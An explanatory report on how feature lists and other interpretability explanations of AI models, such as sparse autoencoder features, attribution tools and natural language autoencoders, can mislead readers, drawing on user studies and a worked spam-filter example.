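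The graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

Hanna and colleagues have made the method available through Neuronpedia, where anyone can produce a graph without writing code, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a graph takes considerable time and effort. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

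## What do people without training take from a ranked feature list?

Anyone can read the short, everyday labels on a ranked feature list, but the list is harder to interpret correctly because it includes no explanation of where the labels came from or what the numbers measure. Suppose someone learns that a filter has classified their email as spam and sees the features from the earlier example, ordered by maximum activation: "greeting phrases" (8.0), "requests for money" (3.0) and "known sender" (1.0).

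| What the reader might conclude | What is actually the case |
|---|---|
| The email contains a greeting, a request for money and a known sender. | Three directions in the model's state were active. Other texts that activate them tend to fit these descriptions. |
| The greeting was the main reason for the verdict. | The greeting feature had the largest raw activation, but the smallest effect of the three. |
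| The known sender was a minor reason for calling the email spam. | The known-sender feature had the largest effect, and it counted against "spam". |
| The labels are the model's own categories. | Another language model probably wrote each label as a guess from example texts. |
| The model took three things into account. | Other features, other layers and the reconstruction error may also have affected the verdict. |

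The first mistake is easy to make because a label looks like a fact about the input, such as "the email contains the word 'transfer'", which anyone can check by reading the email, but a feature's activation is a fact about the model. In the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, one feature's strongest activations are all on mentions of the Space Shuttle. At lower activations, the same feature responds to an article in which someone is "shuttled" somewhere. If "space shuttle" appeared on the list for that article, a reader might expect the text to mention a spacecraft, or decide that the model had badly misunderstood it. The label supports neither conclusion, because the feature may only be responding weakly to the word "shuttled".

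Mistaking activation strength for importance is also understandable, because people normally expect the main reason first when a doctor or a bank lists reasons. A reader who brings that expectation to an activation ranking will misread it even if every label is accurate.

### Studies of SAE features with human participants

Most of the people who have tested tools for SAE features already knew a lot about such features. Five PhD students tried SAEfarer, the tool that Kerrigan and colleagues built, each in a two-hour video call. The call began with a presentation on SAEs, a tutorial, and practice questions to check that the student could interpret the charts. The student then spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier.

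Even with this preparation, some things confused them. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, sometimes too few to work out what a feature represented. If a user copied the snippet into the tool's test box, the feature's activations could change because they had also depended on the rest of the article. Someone without training would have little reason to expect this, since the words are the same.

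The students gave SAEfarer an average of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which corresponds to "Good". This score measures how easy they found the tool to use, not whether their conclusions about the classifier were right. Kerrigan and colleagues also say they haven't tested it with people unfamiliar with SAEs.

Most of the students asked for the full list of active features, but it may not suit other readers. In research on image classifiers that use named concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that users preferred explanations with a handful of concepts. A complete list would leave out less but give an untrained reader many more labels to misinterpret.

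*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool designed for experts on language models. Its users start with a concept instead of a decision. For example, a user looking for "interest" first has to specify whether they mean interest rates, hobbies or attention. The tool then suggests an SAE and features that might match. Users can test these features on their own sentences and steer the model with them to see whether its output changes as expected. Li and colleagues included these checks because a feature's label can be biased or too general, and because a feature that matches a concept doesn't necessarily affect the output. An untrained reader who sees only a finished list can't make these checks.

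Two studies of image models asked people about individual features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people who weren't experts in interpretability looked at images that activate a feature or a single neuron, without being told which it was, and rated each feature or neuron as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Features scored higher than neurons at every layer. This is encouraging for SAEs, but the ratings only measure whether people thought they could see a pattern. Two people could both rate a feature as interpretable while seeing different patterns.

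Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether people could use the pattern they had found. The study used two features from an SAE for a model that processes bird photographs, one that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. For each feature, participants saw five photographs, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation. They described what the feature responded to, then predicted the activations on ten new photographs.

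The average correlation between participants' predictions and the actual activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, where 1 would be perfect. Google's Gemma, working from written captions of the squares, reached 0.66 and 0.88. Most participants had correctly named branches and water, so a roughly correct label didn't guarantee accurate predictions. Some also read more into the images, including one who suggested that the branches feature could relate to the bird's habitat or size.

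These averages may understate how hard the task is for people in general. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five of the 21 participants, whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". Six of the new photographs had low activations in every square, and only seven of the remaining 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Participants took 25 minutes on average to work through two features, and a typical feature list has ten or more.

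None of these studies was designed to test what untrained readers conclude about a particular decision from a feature list ranked by activation. They measured usability, interpretability ratings and predictions of when a feature is active. A reader could do well on all three measures and still believe that the greeting caused the spam verdict.

### A language model in place of the reader

One experiment tested short lists of SAE features as an aid to a decision, but it used a language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, in place of a person. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) trained one model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. In each test, Qwen3-14B saw a text and one model's response to it, and had to judge whether the response came from the toxic model. In some tests, it also saw labels for the one to five SAE features that the paper calls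 most important.

| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Five labelled features therefore improved accuracy by about four percentage points. To judge whether that is a lot, Guo and colleagues compare it with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve. If v is the information available, s is the truth and u(a, s) is the payoff from choosing action a, the ideal decision-maker's average payoff is:

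R(v) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | v]]

The value of the information is R(v) minus the best average payoff without it. Suppose that half of the texts come from the toxic model, and an "insults" label appears on 80% of its lists and 20% of the other model's. Without the list, the best accuracy is 50%. An ideal reader who answers "toxic" only when "insults" appears is right 80% of the time, so the value of the information is 30 percentage points.

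In the experiment, the lists' value to an ideal reader rose up to three features and then levelled off. At three features, the labels alone provided about 96% of the improvement possible from all the available information, but Qwen made little use of them.

An ideal reader has a large advantage over someone seeing their first feature list, because it knows from past cases how often each kind of list goes with each model. A first-time reader might reasonably take "insults" as a sign that the text is about insults, without knowing how often that label appears for a harmless model.

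The results may also not carry over to people for other reasons. Qwen wrote the feature labels, so it may have found them easier to interpret than a person would. Its instructions were different when it saw features, including an extra line telling it to act as a security analyst. This could account for some of the difference, but it can't explain why accuracy kept rising as more features were added to the same instructions. Qwen was also asked how a model had been trained, while a reader of the spam list wants to know why a model gave one particular answer.

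### Word highlights and importance charts

Researchers have more evidence about how people interpret other kinds of explanation, such as texts with the important words highlighted and charts that rank a model's inputs, but this evidence applies only indirectly to feature lists. A highlighted word is part of the input, while a feature label describes something inside the model, so readers of feature lists can also be misled by the description.

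Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged, with a model's help, whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction increased people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and highlighting random words increased it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about how the model reached its prediction, so they can't have helped by making that clearer. Perhaps they made people read more carefully or rely more on the model's advice. Better decisions with an explanation therefore don't show that people understood it.

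Conversely, an accurate explanation can make no difference to decisions. In a second experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and 1 percentage points. The explanations contained little useful information that people weren't already using. Similarly, someone who can easily recognise spam may be no more accurate with a feature list, whether or not they read it correctly.

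Evidence on whether explanations help people who use AI is mixed. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which adding an explanation didn't significantly improve the decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites another meta-analysis, in which explanations improved performance, although the effect seems to depend on the type of explanation, the task and the user's expertise.

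Readers can also misjudge importance when an explanation shows it directly. In a 2022 experiment, Hendrik Schuff and colleagues gave lay people texts in which each word's colour showed its importance to a model, then asked how important the words had been. Irrelevant properties, such as word length, influenced the answers. A long or vivid feature label might have a similar effect, although the experiment didn't test labels.

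Technical training doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using common interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Those charts were meant to show how much each input matters. Activations don't measure that, so untrained readers are unlikely to do better with them.

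The numbers may also lead people to trust the list too much. Truss and colleagues describe a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people with and without a background in AI placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations. An activation of 8.0 listed next to one of 3.0 looks like a precise comparison, but the two may not share a unit.

In another study that Truss and colleagues describe, incorrect explanations led people to infer flawed reasoning strategies, even when the AI's advice was correct, and the flawed strategies persisted after people stopped working with the AI. Since many feature labels are inaccurate, someone could learn a false rule about spam from a filter that classifies emails correctly.

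### Judging a model by whether its concepts fit

How sensible a list looks may influence readers more than the quality of the model behind it. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) tested this with concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that first score an image for named concepts, such as "red bill" for a bird, and then choose a category using only those scores. Unlike SAE features, the concepts have names from the start. Each concept's contribution to the answer is also easy to calculate, because it is the concept's score multiplied by a weight.

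Fifty participants each saw the active concepts for 30 images. A number next to each concept showed its contribution, in green if the concept supported the model's answer and red if it opposed it. In one example, a red bill contributed 1.22 and a white belly contributed 0.001. The participants judged whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a five-point scale from "almost sure it's wrong" to "almost sure it's right". Each model's trust score was the average of these judgements.

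People's trust in a model correlated strongly (0.94) with the share of its active concepts that were present in the image. The correlation between trust and the models' accuracy was −0.47, which was not significantly different from zero. The reported p-values imply that these figures are based on only eight models, so the negative sign means little. But there was no indication that people trusted the more accurate models more.

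A model can be accurate while using concepts that don't fit the image. In tests on bird photographs, one of the models that Panousis and Marcos built was right 83.2% of the time, although only about 15% of its active concepts matched the image. Another was right 77.5% of the time, with about 54% of its concepts matching. Someone judging by the concepts would probably prefer the second model, even though it makes more mistakes. Mismatched concepts are a good reason to doubt a model's explanation, but not to conclude that its answer is wrong.

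These readers could see the size and direction of each contribution, which an activation ranking doesn't show. The study didn't test whether they understood the numbers, so they may have relied mostly on whether the concepts matched the image. If the top labels on the spam list were "requests for money" and "suspicious links", many people would probably accept the verdict, whatever those features had contributed to it.

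Relying on what seems sensible can also make people dismiss a correct explanation. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the features behind a model's "freight car" answer included ones for containers, wheels and graffiti. Freight cars in the training images often had graffiti on them, and the model had come to rely on it. But a reader might assume that the feature's label was wrong, because graffiti seems like an odd reason to call something a freight car.

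The researchers removed features like this one for seven categories with similar problems. The model got better at distinguishing images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its general accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. A feature that seems out of place can therefore be one of the most useful features on a list, if someone has measured its effect.

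### Feeling that you understand

Adding a plain-language explanation is one obvious way to help people with a list or chart that is hard to read. In August 2026, Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people and showed them charts explaining models' predictions in seven scenarios, including credit risk and product defects. Everyone saw each chart both with and without an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they used a five-point scale to rate a statement about understanding how the model works and another about trusting its prediction.

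| | Chart only | Chart with text | Difference in the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | +0.35 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | +0.26 |

The increases were similar among the 75 participants who passed all attention and honesty checks, and in an earlier group of 63 people who read texts by an older model. They were largest among people who rarely used such charts. Understanding rose most for the two charts that people had found hardest, a heatmap of a circuit board and a dense plot of the effects of many inputs on a quality score.

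So the text made people feel that they understood more, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they did, because nobody had to interpret a chart and give an answer that could be right or wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol had misread a chart but explained it fluently, the ratings might have risen just as much. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text could create an illusion of understanding, and recommend that future studies use comprehension checks and test whether people can spot errors.

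The rise in trust is even harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to present the charts as decision support and to mention relevant improvements in accuracy. For the circuit board, for example, it wrote that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Reading this could increase someone's trust without helping them read the heatmap. More trust is an improvement only when it is warranted, and the study didn't compare people's trust with whether the predictions were correct.

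Nearly all of the increase in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. That doesn't show that perceived understanding caused the trust, because Truss and colleagues measured both after people had seen the text, and a reassuring text could have raised both.

The time people spent on the page is also inconclusive. They spent about 5% longer when the page included text, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time they would have spent working out the chart.

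The participants weren't typical of people without training. About 89% had a bachelor's or master's degree, and 59% reported using tools for explaining AI at least weekly. People who used such tools less gained more, which suggests that a less experienced group might feel even more helped, but it might also be less able to notice a mistake in the text.

A reader who sees "greeting phrases" in first place on the spam list could give the highest rating to "I understand how the model works" and still misread the list. The rating would not reveal the mistake, but asking whether the model would have been more or less confident without the known sender would. The same reader would probably answer "less", because the feature is on a list of apparent reasons for "spam", but the correct answer is "more".

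### The reasons that lenders give

Many people in the United States already receive short lists of reasons for a decision, because lenders have to explain why they refused an application. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or state that the applicant's score was too low.

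The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons, but its official commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This is similar to keeping only the top few features by activation, except that a lender can't leave out a principal reason for the refusal, while an activation cutoff can easily remove the feature with the largest effect.

The reasons must also be factors that the lender considered. The commentary describes a way for a lender that uses a points system to choose these reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. This is close to an effect ranking with an average as the baseline. It measures each factor's effect on the score and selects only factors that counted against the applicant.

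The choice of baseline also matters, since the commentary allows a comparison with the average for all applicants too. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 10 for time in their current job. People who barely passed averaged 40 and 25, while all applicants averaged 55 and 28. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 15 points short on time in the job and 10 short on income, so time in the job comes first. Compared with all applicants, they are 25 points short on income and 18 short on time in the job, so income comes first. Both lists would be accurate, but the applicant could draw different conclusions from them about what to change.

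An activation ranking would be a poor way to choose such reasons. Suppose a lender used a neural network and reported its three most active features. One might be active for almost every applicant, another might have helped the application, and the third might be mislabeled. The Act makes no exception for complicated models, so the lender would still have to identify what had counted against the applicant.

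Even a list that meets these requirements can leave an applicant unsure what it means. According to the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. Most applicants can probably guess that it was too short, because they know the list contains only reasons for refusal. The reader of an activation ranking can't infer in the same way whether "known sender" counted for or against the result.

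## How can a feature list be presented so that readers are not misled?

Applicants who receive a lender's list know that every item counted against them. A feature list can be just as clear if it shows whether each feature made the answer more or less likely, which alternative the answer is compared with, and how much the list leaves out. Some evidence supports each of these additions, but most of it is about whether the information is correct, with very little on whether readers understand it.

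### Monitor, a tool with both orders

Monitor, a tool the research organisation Transluce released in October 2024, lets people chat with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and see what is active inside the model. Its activation mode sorts by strength relative to the usual range, and its attribution mode sorts by estimated effect on the output. Users can switch between the two to notice when something is strongly active but has little influence, or the reverse.

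Monitor ranks neurons, not SAE features. It displays descriptions from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used a language model to describe every neuron in the Llama model. Since one neuron can respond to several unrelated things, its description may be less exact than a good feature label. But neurons and features sometimes behave similarly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied addition in the base version of the same model. Switching off 28 neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%, and switching off 87 learned features for addition lowered it to 30.6%. What works for presenting neurons will probably work for features too.

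Monitor also filters out uninteresting neurons and groups the rest into clusters of related concepts to make the list easier to read. Users can go from a cluster back to its individual neurons, their descriptions and the texts that activate them. This is useful because a cluster's name summarises descriptions that are themselves summaries, and either step can introduce a mistake.

Filtering items out of the list is riskier than clustering them. A neuron that tracks punctuation may be uninteresting but still affect the answer, so hiding it would make the list look more sensible while explaining less. A tool could reduce this risk by showing how many items it has hidden and how large their combined effect is.

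Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a similar desktop tool that used SAE features, but the company had retired it by February 2026.

### Why Llama got 9.8 and 9.11 the wrong way round

Steinhardt's *Scalably Understanding AI with AI* describes using a tool called Monitor to investigate why language models have often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In attribution mode, Monitor showed a cluster of neurons related to Bible verses. The cluster didn't appear in activation mode, so a user who saw only the activation list would have had no reason to suspect those neurons.

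Transluce then tested the cluster's effect on 1,280 number comparisons. Switching off 500 neurons related to Bible verses raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 76%, while switching off random neurons left it between 54% and 57%. That is about 270 more correct answers, far too many to be due to chance, though almost a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

The experiment is good evidence that these neurons contribute to the error, but they could do so in several ways. They may lead the model to read the numbers as chapter and verse, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. They may respond to any numbering of this kind, including software versions, in which case their label is too narrow. Or they may interfere with how the model handles decimals. Under all three explanations, switching the neurons off would help. Asking the model to compare 212.8 with 212.11 might help distinguish the explanations,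 because no book of the Bible has 212 chapters.

Another cluster, about climbing, proved irrelevant. A reader could easily have invented an explanation for that one too, because American climbers grade a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.8, so a cluster needs to be tested even when it seems to make sense.

The Bible neurons are probably not the whole cause either. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found that the same Llama model makes this mistake in chat and question-and-answer formats but answers correctly in a simpler format. Sandoval fixed the error completely by changing any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads at layer 10, while changing only seven did not fix it. Because two quite different changes can improve the answers, a careful list would describe the Bible neurons as contributing to the error rather than as the reason for it.

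There is less evidence that other people can use the tool this way. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the organisation's founding letter, reports fixing a similar mistake, in which the model counted zero "r"s in "berry". This is encouraging, but it is one person's account of one error.

### Removing generic features with a contrasting input

An activation ranking often begins with features that would be active on almost any input. One remedy is to run the model on a second input and remove the features that are active on both.

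Templeton and colleagues found this kind of filtering especially important for images, where a set of features with no specific content was strongly active on many pictures. They listed the features active on an image of the Golden Gate Bridge and removed any that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The first remaining feature was for the bridge, the next two were for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, and the fourth was for landmarks and nature trails. They call the filtering very useful, but they give examples instead of measuring how often it helps.

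The choice of comparison email determines which features are removed from the list. Suppose we compare the spam email with a legitimate email that has the same greeting and also comes from someone the recipient knows. The comparison removes "greeting phrases" and "known sender" and keeps "requests for money". The remaining list is a good description of what is unusual about the spam email, but it omits "known sender", which had the largest effect on the verdict.

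An all-or-nothing filter can also remove a feature that is active on both inputs but much stronger on one. Sandoval's results suggest this happens in practice. At layer 10, the formats that produced the wrong answer and the format that produced the right one shared 80% of their features, and some of the features were 1.5 times as strong in the failing formats. Subtracting one input's activations from the other's would keep such differences visible. The list should then have a heading like "stronger here than in the comparison email", because it shows only that difference.

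### Grouping related features

Grouping matters more with larger SAEs. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their smallest SAE, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Those eleven features could fill a short list, or each could activate too weakly to appear on it.

A tool can group features by label or by decoder direction. Labels are easier for readers to follow, but a wrong label puts a feature in the wrong group. Grouping by direction avoids that problem, and Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions usually have related meanings. However, the meanings change gradually, so someone still has to decide where each group ends. Around a feature for immunology, for example, the researchers found features for particular diseases, for vaccines and, further away, for legal and social immunity.

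A group's total can also hide opposing effects within the group. If "requests for money" adds 1.2 to the preference for "spam" while "payment received" subtracts 1.0, a reader who sees only "money, 0.2" may conclude that money hardly mattered. A better list shows the supporting and opposing effects separately, with the individual features available underneath.

Grouping also lets researchers test related features together. Switching off a whole group, as Transluce did with the 500 neurons, can reveal an effect that researchers would miss by switching off one feature at a time, when another feature can substitute for it.

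### Direction, alternative and coverage

The simplest way to show direction is to list the features that pushed towards the answer separately from those that pushed away from it. Panousis and Marcos used green and red numbers for the same purpose. There is no direct evidence that readers understand either format, so the main argument for showing direction is what goes wrong without it, as with the label "known sender".

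The list also needs to name the alternative that the model's answer is compared with. In the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues compared "Sacramento" with "Albany". They note that one can also compare an answer with the average score of all possible next tokens, to study why the model chose "Sacramento" over words in general. A heading such as "Why Sacramento rather than Albany?" shows readers which comparison the effects are based on.

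Coverage is harder to report, because a list can account for much more of the model's state than of its decision. In the GPT-2 experiment in *From Correlation to Cause*, fifteen name features explained 31% of the variance in the state at one layer, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE. But removing all fifteen lowered the model's preference for the correct name by only about 10%. If a tool displayed "31% covered" above these features, many people would probably think the features accounted for 31% of the model's decision.

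Even a percentage of the effect can be confusing. The three features in the spam example have effects of 0.4, 1.2 and −2.0, which add up to −0.4. The logit difference is 1.0, so the list's share of it is −40%. It is clearer to switch off all the listed features together and report what happens. If their effects add up, the logit difference rises from 1.0 to 1.4 and the model still classifies the email as spam. The three features therefore don't explain the classification, and something else in the model must favour "spam".

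### Prose in place of a list

A tool could also replace the list with a written description. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this with two language models. The first turns a vector from the model's internal state into a few short paragraphs, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. If h is the original vector, z the text and R(z) the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of:

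‖h − R(z)‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs trained for three of Anthropic's Claude models. The rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variance. The formula does not require the text to be readable, so the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the first model for drifting too far from that style.

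Prose can express things that a list of labels can't, such as a plan. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man grabbing a carrot. The NLA's text for the end of that line suggested that the model was already preparing to end the next line with "rabbit". Prose can also reveal information that the model holds but doesn't report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better reading NLA descriptions of its own internal states than reading the original text.

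But NLAs also make false statements about the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, cites a description that included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an NLA that, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a source the passage didn't mention. They found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

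The second model only weakly discourages false statements, even though a wrong description should make the vector harder to rebuild. On average, deleting true statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a problem with the goal itself. To rebuild a vector, the text only has to identify it, much as a postcode can identify a street without describing it.

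Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true statements and penalising false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made them vague. For a passage about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA named two wrong universities, while the heavily supervised one mentioned only a "likely university setting", which is safer but less informative.

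Readers can check claims about the input by looking at the input, but the claims that matter for explaining a decision are about the model's reasoning, and these are much harder to check. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLA descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and their better NLA design didn't raise them. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs gave no advantage over just reading the conversation when predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

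Researchers can test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" (and related words to match), turned both versions back into vectors, and pushed the model's state along the difference. The couplet then ended in the new rhyme about half the time, which supports the claim that the state influences the rhyme. However, replacing the original state with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Like an activation ranking, an untested description includes no measure of effect.

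The sentences may persuade readers more than the labels do. Anthropic subtitled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", though it also warned that descriptions can be wrong and recommended reading them for themes and checking findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such wording will treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence. They don't test this on readers, but Truss and colleagues found that added text made people feel they understood charts better, which gives some reason for concern.

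Prose isn't necessarily shorter, either. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each vector, so describing every token of the 20-token spam email would take around 10,000 tokens. Describing only the differences between two inputs might be more practical. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did something similar with pairs of models, one of which had learned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions of the difference revealed the word in most cases. It isn't yet known whether this would work for a spam email and a legitimate one.

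### The spam list in two versions

*From Correlation to Cause* recommends calling a feature a candidate until an intervention changes the model's behaviour in the predicted direction, and a finding afterwards. We can therefore rewrite the spam list in two ways, depending on whether anyone has tested the features. Suppose the email includes "Hello", "your cousin" and "please send me 200 dollars today".

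The first version claims only what the model represented:

> The filter marked your email as spam. We found three patterns in one part of the filter's internal state as it processed the email. They are listed in the order they appeared, not by importance. We have not tested whether they affected the decision.

| Where the pattern was strongest | Texts that usually produce it | Strength for this pattern |
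|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | Greetings | Low |
| "your cousin" | Messages from people the recipient knows | High |
| "please send me 200 dollars today" | Requests for money | Medium |

> These descriptions may be inaccurate, and there may be other patterns that we did not find.

The original list had only the label "known sender", which looks like a fact about the email. The new wording describes the texts that usually produce the pattern, so it remains true even if the sender is a stranger pretending to be a cousin. "Pattern" replaces "feature" because many people would think a feature of an email is something written in it.

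The list leaves out the numbers because readers might use them to make comparisons that they don't support. The greeting's 8.0 becomes "low" because it is a fifth of the high level used for comparison earlier, while the known sender's 1.0 becomes "high" because it is four-fifths of its own high level. Sorting by these labels would put the known sender first and suggest that it was the main reason for the verdict. Following the order of the email avoids that suggestion. Quoting the words gives readers something to check, although the patterns can also depend on the text before those words.

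The second version is possible once someone has run the tests. It uses the effects from the earlier example and assumes that they add up when all three features are off:

> The filter chose "spam" over "not spam" with a score of 1.0. It would have chosen "not spam" if the score had been below zero. We switched off three patterns in its internal state, separately and then together, and measured the score again.

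| What we switched off | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern for requests for money | −0.2 | Changed to "not spam" |
| The pattern for greetings | 0.6 | Still "spam", but less strongly |
| The pattern for known senders | 3.0 | Still "spam", and more strongly |
| All three patterns | 1.4 | Still "spam", and slightly more strongly |

> The first two patterns pushed the filter towards "spam", and the third pushed it away. Something else also pushed it towards "spam".

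This version names the alternative and gives outcomes instead of effects. "Changed to 'not spam'" is easier to understand than an effect of 1.2 because the reader doesn't need to know what a logit is. The list is now ordered from the strongest push towards "spam" to the strongest push away from it. The row for all three patterns prevents the reader from assuming that the list is a complete explanation.

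The wording also describes only what the test changed. The test switched off one pattern inside the filter and left the email's words in place, so it doesn't show that the email would have been accepted if the sender had not asked for money. Deleting that request could change many patterns at once, so someone would have to run the edited email through the filter before advising the sender.

Nobody has tested either version on readers. A test of either could use the earlier question about how sure the filter would have been without the known sender. Readers of the second version should answer "more sure", while the correct answer for readers of the first is that they can't tell.
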